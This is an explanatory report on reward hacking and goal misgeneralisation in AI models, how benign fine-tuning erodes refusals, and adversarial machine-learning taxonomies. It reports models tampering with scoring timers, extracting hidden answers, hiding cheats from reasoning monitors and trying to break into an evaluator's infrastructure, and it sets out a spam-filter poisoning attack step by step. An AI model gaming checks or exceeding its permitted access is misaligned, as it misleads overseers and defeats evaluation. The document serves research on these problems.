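# Security classifications built around an attacker, and AI failures that have none

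## What did the first security frameworks for machine learning take a threat to be?

Adversarial machine learning studies how people attack systems that learn from data, and how to build systems that withstand those attacks. It developed in the 2000s around spam filters and network intrusion detectors, which learn from examples to tell harmful traffic from harmless traffic, and which some people have a reason to fool. Researchers classified failures by what an attacker can do and what the attacker wants. Present-day AI models can also fail without an attacker, because training itself can leave a model doing things that neither its developers nor its users intended. Whether the older classification can include such failures depends a good deal on what its makers assumed.

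The fullest early statement came from the University of California, Berkeley. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) sketched a classification of attacks, with an intrusion detector as the running example. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) extended the sketch into a framework with a formal game and tried it on a working spam filter.

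### Assets, goals and attackers

The 2010 framework defines security as protecting assets from attackers. An asset is anything worth protecting, such as the computers a virus scanner protects. A security goal is a requirement whose violation compromises an asset, in whole or in part. An attacker, also called an "adversary" in the literature, is an agent outside the system who tries to violate its security goals. A threat model describes the motives and capabilities of the attackers a system must withstand, so it includes bad luck and bad design only as things an attacker could exploit.

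Barreno and colleagues give a classifier two security goals, both of which mention attackers. The integrity goal is to keep attackers from reaching the system's assets, and the availability goal is to keep them from interfering with normal operation. Integrity typically fails through false negatives, when the classifier passes harmful input as benign and the input reaches the assets. Availability typically fails through false positives, when the classifier flags benign input as harmful and the system turns away legitimate users.

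In the 2010 paper's examples of motives, a virus author wants the virus to slip through, and an unscrupulous merchant wants a filter to block traffic to a competitor's shop. The paper deliberately assumes a strong attacker who knows the training algorithm and often part or all of the training data, because common practice in computer security is to overestimate the opponent rather than underestimate him.

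### Three axes, eight classes

The classification has three axes. The first, influence, separates causative attacks, which alter what the system learns by way of its training data, from exploratory attacks, which exploit the trained system and leave its training alone. The axis of security violation separates attacks on integrity from attacks on availability. Specificity separates targeted attacks, aimed at one particular input, from indiscriminate attacks, which succeed if any of a broad class of inputs goes wrong; Barreno and colleagues treat this axis especially as a spectrum. Two options on each of three axes give eight classes, and all eight have a spam-filter version:

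| | Integrity: spam gets in | Availability: the user loses legitimate mail |
|---|---|---|
| **Causative, targeted** | Train the filter to miss one particular spam message | Train the filter to block one particular legitimate message |
| **Causative, indiscriminate** | Train the filter to miss any one of several spam variants | Train the filter to block ordinary mail broadly |
| **Exploratory, targeted** | Disguise one chosen spam message | Bury one person's inbox under bounces and angry replies |
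| **Exploratory, indiscriminate** | Disguise whichever spam turns out to pass | Bury any of several inboxes in the same way |

The two cells at the bottom right look a little forced, because the attack they describe has little to do with machine learning. The attacker sends spam with the victim's address forged as the sender, and the victim is flooded with replies. Barreno and colleagues concede that exploratory availability attacks on the learning component itself are uncommon, and they suspect that an attacker who cannot influence training has easier ways to deny service.

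The categories also changed from one version to the next. In 2006 an availability attack meant one that caused so many errors, of both kinds, that the system became useless, and exploratory attacks were mainly ways to discover information about the learner. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, added privacy as another kind of violation, but this category still assumed an attacker, one who uses a system's responses to infer confidential training data. *A Framework for Secure Learning* (2019), a textbook chapter built on the two Berkeley papers, still sorts threats by three properties.

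### One attack in full

All four of the 2010 authors had already worked with others on an attack that fills one of the eight cells, which Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, describe in detail. Their target was SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads at the time. SpamBayes gives every word a score based on how often it has turned up in spam and in legitimate mail (which programmers call ham). If s is the share of spam messages in the training set that contain the word, and h is the share of ham messages that contain it, the raw score is

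score = s / (s + h)

Each word's score ranges from 0, if it occurs only in ham, to 1, if it occurs only in spam. The filter shifts the scores of rare words towards a default value, then combines the scores of a new message's most informative words into an overall score between 0 and 1. By default, it labels the message ham if the overall score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise.

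Suppose a spammer wants the victim to give up on the filter. The spammer sends messages containing an entire English dictionary, 98,568 words in the experiment. The victim's organisation correctly labels these messages as spam and retrains the filter every week on its incoming mail. After retraining, the filter treats every word in the dictionary as stronger evidence of spam than before.

In an invented example, a training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, and one word appears in ten of the ham messages and none of the spam. Adding 101 dictionary messages, about 1% of the total, raises that word's raw score from 0 to roughly 0.91. A common word that appears in 500 ham and 50 spam messages moves much less, from 0.09 to 0.23. Huang and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off for the attacker, since rare words are the easiest to corrupt but appear in fewer future messages.

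In the 2010 tests, on inboxes of about 1,000 messages, a filter trained without attack messages passed 97% of legitimate mail. When dictionary messages made up 1% of the training set, it passed 66%. When the attackers replaced the dictionary with a list of words common in Usenet newsgroups, including slang and misspellings, the figure fell to 47%. The 1% figure makes the attack look somewhat more efficient than it was, because the attack messages are enormous. Nelson and colleagues point out that in a larger test, Usenet messages amounting to 2% of the mail held 6.4 times as many words and symbols as all the original mail.

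On the three axes, this attack is causative (it works through the training data), an attack on availability (legitimate mail is blocked) and indiscriminate (it doesn't matter which legitimate mail is blocked). The same researchers also built a targeted version, in which a contractor who wants to keep a rival's bid from arriving sends spam containing the names of the rival's company, products and employees. The filter then learns to classify the bid as spam.

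Barreno and colleagues also tested a defence called Reject On Negative Impact. It trains small filters with and without each new message, compares their accuracy on mail whose labels are known, and discards the message if it lowers accuracy too much. The defence caught every dictionary message but did much worse against the targeted attack. It also discarded about 3% of the messages that were not part of any attack. The retrained filter then caught 87% of spam, up from 80%, while its accuracy on ham fell from 97% to 95%. Some ordinary mail had apparently been making the filter worse at catching spam, though nobody had sent it for that purpose. Barreno and colleagues call the result interesting and suggest that such messages may happen to share features with attacks.

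### Security as a game

The 2010 framework turns all of this into a game with two players. The defender moves first and chooses a learning procedure, H. The attacker then chooses how to shape the data. In a causative game the attacker picks one procedure that affects the training set and another that affects the inputs the finished classifier will meet; in an exploratory game, only the latter. Then the game runs: H turns the training set into a classifier f, the classifier labels a fresh set of inputs, and the defender adds up the cost,

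total cost = Σ C(x, f(x), y)

where C is the cost of giving input x the label f(x) when its true label is y. The axes shape the game. Influence settles which moves the attacker has, and the other two settle where the cost falls: on false negatives for an integrity attack, on a handful of inputs for a targeted one. In the dictionary attack, the attacker's move is to add the dictionary messages to the training set, and the cost sits on every piece of ham that goes missing.

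The attacker and the defender each have a cost function. To keep the explanation simple, Barreno and colleagues treat the two as opposed, so that a loss to the defender is a similar gain to the attacker. They say their arguments extend to other cost functions. The simplification matters little for a spam filter, but it assumes that there is a second player with interests.

The defender's choice of H usually comes down to a formula that most of machine learning shares:

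f* = the f in Ω that minimises Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f)

Ω is the set of candidate classifiers, and the sum runs over the training examples. The loss ℓ measures how far the classifier's answer f(x) is from the true label y. The regularisation term ρ penalises complicated classifiers, which tend to memorise their training data, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. In 2006 the group had listed this term among its defences, reasoning that a smoother classifier leaves an attacker less to exploit.

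The loss in this formula is an approximation that developers minimise because they often cannot express precisely and efficiently how bad an error is. The 2010 paper mentions this in half a sentence and concentrates on stationarity, the assumption that the training data and the data seen in use come from the same distribution. Low loss in training implies low loss in use only if this assumption holds, and an attacker who controls some of the data can easily break it. Barreno and colleagues call learning under a broken stationarity assumption the crux of the secure learning problem.

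They also assume that labels are binary, with 1 for malicious input and 0 for benign, and that the learner has correct labels both for training and for calculating costs. Those labels might come from a person sorting examples by hand, or from running a suspicious program on a test machine and watching what it does.

These assumptions are sensible for spam and intrusion detection. Spammers have money at stake and change tactics when a filter catches them. Almost every message either is spam or isn't, and its recipient can usually tell which by reading it. Filters retrain on whatever arrives, so anyone with an email account can write a small part of the training set. Barreno and colleagues define failure as "causing the learning system to produce errors", which excludes few errors in a field where somebody is usually causing them.

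### Alignment and the objective a model learns

The same paper remarks that "the attacker and defender would not be adversaries if their goals were aligned". In AI research, alignment concerns a different pair, the developer and the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a common definition of alignment as the process of making an AI's goals, values and behaviours consistent with what its creators or operators intend. It adds that scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's models have, so in practice research pursues the more limited aim of making AI behave as intended. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that people who use the word often disagree about which object they are trying to align, as well as what properties it should have. On the behavioural reading, a model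 is misaligned when it behaves in ways its developers and users did not intend because of what it has learned, rather than because it lacks ability.

The specified objective can differ from the learned objective. The specified objective is the reward or loss that developers write down and train on, the ℓ of the formula above or its equivalent. The learned objective is what the trained model's behaviour actually pursues. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a thought experiment. Developers train an agent to reach the door in a maze, and every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, so the reward does not distinguish between them. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may competently head for a red object instead of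 a door, even though nobody has tampered with anything.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between an objective that an observer infers from a system's behaviour and one that the system represents internally and searches for ways to achieve. Even a bottle cap has an objective in the first sense, to behave like a bottle cap, but describing it that way is not useful. Whether a given model has a learned objective in the second sense is an empirical question. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the ideal objective, which is what the designers intended. A gap between the ideal and specified objectives produces specification gaming, also called reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In the maze example, the gap is between the specified objective and the learned one.

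### Two ways of telling safety from security

People usually class misalignment as AI safety and the Berkeley attacks as AI security. They distinguish safety from security in two main ways.

One way to separate safety from security is by intent. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) define safety as a system's avoiding unintended harmful outcomes, and security as its resilience against intentional attacks. They give the example of sending a message. Noise on the line can garble it by accident, and a checksum, a short number computed from the text, lets the recipient notice. A checksum doesn't protect against someone who alters the message on purpose, because that person can compute a new one. The sender then needs an authentication code that depends on a secret key, even though the damage to the message may be identical.

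The other way to distinguish safety from security is by the direction of harm. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) write that safety typically means protecting the world from the system, while security means protecting the system from malicious outsiders. They use this distinction to explain a disagreement about jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its guardrails. Critics say that the bomb-making instructions a jailbroken model produces are too naive to hurt anyone, which is an objection about harm to the world. A security researcher can agree and still count the jailbreak as a failure, because an outsider has broken a property the system was supposed to keep.

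Sorting by intent and sorting by the direction of harm often give the same result. If a hacker takes over a self-driving car and crashes it, both methods class the takeover as a security failure and the crash as a safety failure. The results seem to differ when a criminal plans a fraud using a model that has not been tampered with or tricked. Sorting by intent favours treating this as a security problem, while sorting by direction puts it under safety because the harm runs from the system outwards. Intent can also be hard to judge. Qi and colleagues mention users who feed a model hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun, as happened with Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

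Safety and security work also differ mathematically. Much safety work minimises expected loss, as in the training formula, assuming that accidents follow fairly stable probabilities. Security work minimises the worst loss an opponent can inflict because, as Qi and colleagues explain, a fault that ordinary use would trigger once in a million times may be one that an attacker can trigger every time.

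Both Lin and colleagues and Qi and colleagues place misalignment under safety. Lin and colleagues list misaligned objectives among the non-malicious causes of failure, and Qi and colleagues list alignment, including reward hacking, among safety problems. But neither way of separating safety from security has become standard. Cisco (2025), which sells security products and has its own framework to promote, found that researchers, policymakers and practitioners still defined the two terms inconsistently. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) had already found inconsistencies and overlaps in how the terms were used for power grids, nuclear plants and telecommunications networks. Funding has nonetheless followed the distinction. Qi and colleagues note that the US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems explicitly excluded research on securing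 such systems against adversaries, while a separate programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded that research.

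## How can a model learn the wrong objective when nobody interferes?

The Berkeley researchers could discuss the gap between a training loss and what developers want only briefly. That gap matters much more in reinforcement learning, where a model tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Developers now train language models this way on large numbers of coding and maths problems. A model can learn to raise its score in ways that nobody wanted.

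### How a shortcut takes over

Suppose developers want a model to write working programs. They can't check a program in every possible case, so they reward the share of automated tests that it passes. This share is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. At first, the model's policy (how likely it is to take each action in each situation) produces mostly honest attempts, but occasionally it produces a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers without solving the problem. That program passes the tests, so the training update makes similar programs more likely. The model then writes more of them, and they are rewarded too, which raises the rate of cheating further. This happens whether or not the model has any notion that it is cheating.

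A toy calculation gives a sense of the speed. Say that an honest solution earns 0.6 on average, because some problems are too hard, and that a cheat earns 0.9. The model starts out cheating 1% of the time, and each update multiplies an action's weight by e to the power of its average reward. After t updates, the odds of cheating are

odds(t) = (0.01 / 0.99) × e^(0.9t) / e^(0.6t) = e^(0.3t) / 99

The odds grow by a factor of e^0.3, or about 1.35, with each update. They reach 1 to 1 when e^(0.3t) = 99, after ln(99) / 0.3, or about 15 updates. In the table, "real value" is zero for a cheat and equal to the reward for an honest solution.

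| Updates | Share of cheats | Average reward | Average real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 4% | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 17% | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 48% | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 80% | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 99% | 0.90 | 0.01 |

Developers who watched only the average reward would think that training was going well.

The calculation leaves out a lot. Honest skill usually improves during training, and if honest solutions came to earn more than 0.9, cheating would start to decline. A cheat that the model never tries can't earn anything. Developers often penalise a model for drifting too far from its starting point, which can halt the growth of cheating early. They can also use a monitor. If it caught a third of the cheats and scored those zero, the average cheat would earn 0.6 and the odds of cheating would stop changing. But the toy model treats all cheats alike. In a real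 model, the kinds that the monitor missed would still earn 0.9, so training would favour them. The toy model also treats cheating and honesty as two separate quantities, whereas an update to a real model can change its behaviour on tasks it has never seen.

### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition of the problem. Write J₁(π) for the reward that a policy π can expect under the true reward function, and J₂(π) for what it can expect under the proxy. The pair of reward functions is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

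J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, the proxy ranks some worse policy above some better one.

The paper's example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room at 1. Suppose the proxy rewards only the attic. Cleaning the attic instead of the other two rooms then raises the proxy reward from 0 to 1 but lowers the true value from 2 to 1, so the proxy and the true reward form a hackable pair. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, raising the proxy reward never lowers the true value. That proxy is incomplete but safe to optimise, as long as the robot's only options for each room are to clean it or not.

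That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, has an expected proxy reward of 0.5 and an expected true reward of 0.5. One that always cleans just the kitchen gets a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1, so the worse robot now scores higher on the proxy. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over the set of all randomised policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy the same way. Expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, so when two non-constant rewards rank policies differently, some small shift in those frequencies raises one and lowers the other.

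This theorem has limited practical significance because a single reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, however unlikely training is to go from one policy to the other. Skalse and colleagues say that their conservative definitions weaken their practical conclusions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, such as the model before training. Hacking then means that the policy that scores best on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The toy model seems to meet this definition too, provided that passing tests correlates with working properly among the mostly honest programs it writes at the start.

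### Goodhart's law

Reward hacking is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four mechanisms behind the law.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional kind with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height and ability correlate imperfectly, so the tallest candidates will usually be worse than their height suggests. In the extremal kind, hard optimisation goes beyond the range in which the correlation held. Taller players may be better across the ordinary range of heights, but that is little evidence of how well somebody nine feet tall would play. *Embedded Agency* treats the extremal kind as harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

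The causal kind arises when the proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model, which scores answers in place of human raters. If informative answers tend to be long, the reward model may learn to favour length, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the adversarial kind as adversaries trying to game the proxy. The other three kinds need only a proxy and enough optimisation.

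How much harm comes from optimising a proxy depends on the proxy's errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising the proxy further stops helping the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of errors, the gaps between proxy and goal. Long tails, where very large errors are not especially rare, favour Goodhart's law, presumably because a hard enough search for high scores will find those errors.

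### When the reward is right

A model can also learn the wrong objective when the reward is exactly what the developers intended. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The red door in Hubinger and colleagues' maze was an imagined case, but *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a real one in CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earns 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the experimenters put it somewhere else, the agent often missed it and ran competently to the end of the level.

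The reward had no flaw for the agent to exploit, since running to the end without the coin earned nothing. But getting the coin and reaching the end coincided in training, as the door and the colour red did in the maze. More varied training helps. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), the agent instead kept learning in the changed levels, without receiving any reward information there. Both remedies depend on finding situations where the two goals lead to different behaviour. Such situations are easy to find when only the coin's position has to change, but much harder to find for a language model that people use for almost anything.

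### How often current models cheat

In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, evaluated early versions of OpenAI's o3. According to OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, METR detected attempted reward hacking in roughly 1% of task attempts, but the rate varied a lot between tasks. On a task that asked the model to speed up an operation on a graphics chip, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring function in 5 of 24 runs, for instance by replacing the timer calls so that the recorded time was implausibly short. This looks much like adversarial Goodhart with the model itself as the adversary. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had considered this beyond the models it studied.

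METR (2026) reports a higher rate of detected cheating for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, than for any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software, but gives no percentage. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The cheating also undermined METR's estimate of the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR scored cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it accepted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

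The clearest rates of attempted cheating come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, covers tests in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated system. AISI counted any action outside a test's rules on what the model may attack as attempted cheating, without implying an intent to deceive. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports attempted cheating in 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because the language model it used to review the runs may have missed some cases. It found no clear trend with capability and thinks that the details of training, including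 alignment training, matter a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most likely to search the internet for solutions, which The Decoder connects with the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face.

Other tests give very different numbers. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), rates range from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, reports 57.1% across seven agents, with the two Claude agents at 69% and 76%. When its prompt included a rule about validation, GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62% to 38%, while most of the other agents' rates changed much less. Both judges in *BAITBENCH* were language models, whose verdicts can be wrong. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tries to avoid that problem by building known hacks into text games, so that a program can check with certainty whether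 a model used one. All these percentages depend on how tempting and available the shortcut was, and none is an estimate for everyday use.

Comparisons within a single set of tests are more informative about causes. For *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings, including one where a customer service agent can withhold the rating link from angry customers and another where a sales agent can meet its quota by logging invalid sales. They compared four pairs of open models, each pair being one model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model gamed its task more often, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, since the earlier models sometimes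 got too little done in the more complicated settings to have a chance to cheat. The rise outside coding still suggests that the effects of training extend beyond the tasks that developers rewarded, and in experiments the paper cites, models rewarded for hacks went on to worse misbehaviour.

### Objectives or habits?

We can't tell from cheating rates whether a model is pursuing a goal. The stronger interpretation is that it has an internal objective in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, such as getting a high score. The weaker one is that training has only reinforced a collection of habits, and "the model wants reward" is shorthand for them.

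The toy model supports the habit explanation, since it ends up cheating 99% of the time and has only two weights. A real model could do something similar, for example by marking every difficult test to be skipped without reasoning about how its work is scored. Some evidence is consistent with this. AISI found that models often did not mention their cheating in their written reasoning. The Decoder reports that there was no reasoning trace in 87% of Claude Opus 4.7's cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of its cases. Opus 4.7 controls how much reasoning it writes, so a missing trace is weak evidence for that model. However, METR (2025) found that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough for a monitor to notice. The cheats that models don't mention may therefore mostly be ones simple enough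 to need no written reasoning.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that all six models they tested cheated more, on average, with high reasoning effort than with low, although the error bars overlapped for three of them and every model had at least one setting where the effect reversed. This is the opposite of what might be expected if cheating were a reflex, at least in a model whose reasoning is broadly well behaved. But the two Claude models cheated as much or more with no reasoning at all, so the results don't clearly show whether cheating is a reflex.

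Persistence is better evidence for the stronger reading. AISI had misconfigured one of its tests, making it impossible to solve, and the model under test eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. A fixed habit would have to be remarkably flexible to produce that behavior. But the model's task was to find a hidden string by hacking, so it may have been pursuing that task with too little regard for the rules, rather than any aim of its own.

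The most direct test comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI models. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, ask whether a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about what its grader rewards. They make two copies of a model and train each on invented articles and textbooks. One copy reads that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way of writing a loop in Python) while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary for-loops. The other reads the reverse. Then both copies write code, and the researchers calculate

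grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader favours them − rate when the grader favours loops

If the first copy used comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 40 points. A model that ignored both authorities would score about zero, and one that followed the leadership would have a negative gap. Setting the authorities against each other helps rule out the explanation that a model writes more comprehensions merely because it has read about them.

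Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions of o3 from a training run that included no safety training. The grader gap trended upward over the run, while the gaps between other authorities stayed fairly flat and close to zero. The pattern also appeared in a test of honesty, in which a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it needs the tool. What the model believed the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise much more in the late version than in the early one. As a check, the researchers measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in a weaker reward hacker based on Kimi K2.5.

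A habit of skipping tests doesn't depend on beliefs about graders, so fixed tricks alone are a difficult way to explain these results. The results support a reading between the two, in which the model has a general tendency to work out what the grader wants and supply it. They don't establish that the model values reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately also covers a model that pleases its grader to protect some other aim. Versions of o3 without safety training may also differ from the released one.

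Much of the subject doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved. Skalse and colleagues' definition compares the results of policies, and the cheating rates are based on counts of actions. Even the CoinRun result requires only the weaker reading, because an agent that aims for the end of the level and one that has only learned to run right and jump over obstacles would both miss the coin.

Claims about concealment differ in how much they require of the model. METR worries that future models could appear better behaved because they have learned to evade detection. Training can produce some evasion without the model having any aim, by reinforcing whichever cheats the monitor misses. A model needs more than this to recognise, in a situation unlike any in its training, that nobody is checking, and to behave differently as a result. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model could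 do well on alignment tests and behave badly once grading stops. That prediction holds only if the model keeps track of its grader and acts on its beliefs about the grader, which a collection of habits would not do.

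## Why can harmless or narrow fine-tuning make a model unsafe?

Reward hacking has an obvious source, since the reward pays for the cheat. Fine-tuning can also change a model in ways that no training example asks for. In fine-tuning, a developer takes a finished model and trains it further on a smaller set of examples, usually to suit it to one job. Each example pairs a prompt with an answer, and training adjusts the model's weights to minimise

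loss = − Σ log p(answer | prompt)

where the sum runs over the examples. The formula puts no constraint on prompts outside the set. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on clinical questions gives no examples of how to respond to someone who wants to make a weapon, and the new weights may produce a different response from the old ones.

### Harmless data and lost refusals

Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether those refusals survive ordinary fine-tuning. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, each for one pass through Alpaca or Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of responses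 that scored 5.

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate of harmful responses rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after fine-tuning on Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% after Dolly. For Llama-2, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1% and from 0.6% to 12.1%. The system prompt was the same before and after, so it can't explain the difference. Deliberate training on 100 harmful examples led to a much higher rate (91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo), but nobody in the Alpaca and Dolly runs was trying to make the models less safe.

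Newer models have the same weakness, though its size varies widely. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on up to five kinds of harmless data and measured the average refusal rate over seven benchmarks. The rate fell in 15 of 16 cases. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Model | Refusals before | Maths | Code | Dolly | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
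| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Fine-tuning on code barely changed Qwen3 but brought Llama 3.2 down to 13.6%, so a developer can't tell from the subject of the data how much damage it will do. Seth and colleagues work at Lexsi Labs, which publishes the repair software presented in the paper. Each of their figures comes from a single run.

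Relying on single runs is a problem in this field because results vary with the random seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeated each fine-tuning run five times, changing only the seed. Harmfulness rose in every case, but one small Llama model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of unsafe requests after the same four passes through the Dolly dataset. Given that spread, the large falls in the table are probably real, but the changes of a few points after maths fine-tuning may be noise. The choice of benchmark matters even more. After medical fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 refused 79.5% of the requests in one of Seth and colleagues' benchmarks and 22.1% in another.

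The effect also appears in released models, not just in those that researchers fine-tune to study it. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared released medical models with the general models they came from. Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe had become less safe, while UltraMedical had consistently become safer. General tests can also miss the damage that matters for a particular job. When Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, its refusal rate on a general test fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on prompts meant to make it justify decisions by sex, religion or another protected attribute, the share of answers that did so rose from 67% to 96%. The rate was already high before fine-tuning, so the original safety training had mostly not addressed this problem.

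Two papers from the autumn of 2026 seem to contradict each other about how little fine-tuning data it takes to make a model unsafe. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on as few as 100 Alpaca examples. They compared full fine-tuning, which can change every weight freely, with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources and limits the change in each weight matrix to a few directions. The table shows the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer.

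| Model | Before | 100 examples, full | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, full | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 9.1% |

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety Offset Learning* that fine-tuning on clean Alpaca data changed the harmfulness of three Llama and Qwen models little. On one benchmark, their average harmfulness after training was between 1.00 and 1.13 on a scale from 1 to 5.

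The disagreement is smaller than it looks. One of Wang and colleagues' comparisons used LoRA, the same Llama 3.1 model and 100 Alpaca examples, and harmfulness was 1.01 before and 1.00 after. Guo and colleagues' LoRA run on 100 examples also did no harm. Their alarming figures come from full fine-tuning with small batches and a learning rate (the size of each update) that Qi, Zeng and colleagues had already described as aggressive. Guo and colleagues stress that general ability suffered much less than safety, and in most of their tests it did. But Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing would score 25%, dropped from 69% to 55% after 100 examples and to 28% after 5,000. A developer would presumably notice such a drop. The LoRA figures are closer to normal practice, and for Llama they suggest that LoRA delays the damage without preventing it. Seth and colleagues also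 used LoRA, and their models still lost between 26 and 44 points after fine-tuning on Dolly.

### Why refusals are so easy to lose

The best-known explanation is that safety training changes little beyond the start of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with the base models they came from, which had had no safety training. They fed both versions the same harmful answer, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position k they measured how far apart the two sets of predictions were:

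Dₖ = Σ p_chat(v) × log( p_chat(v) / p_base(v) )

The sum runs over every token v that could come next, and Dₖ is zero when both models give each token the same probability. Dₖ was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Once a harmful answer had started, the chat model would continue it much as the base model would.

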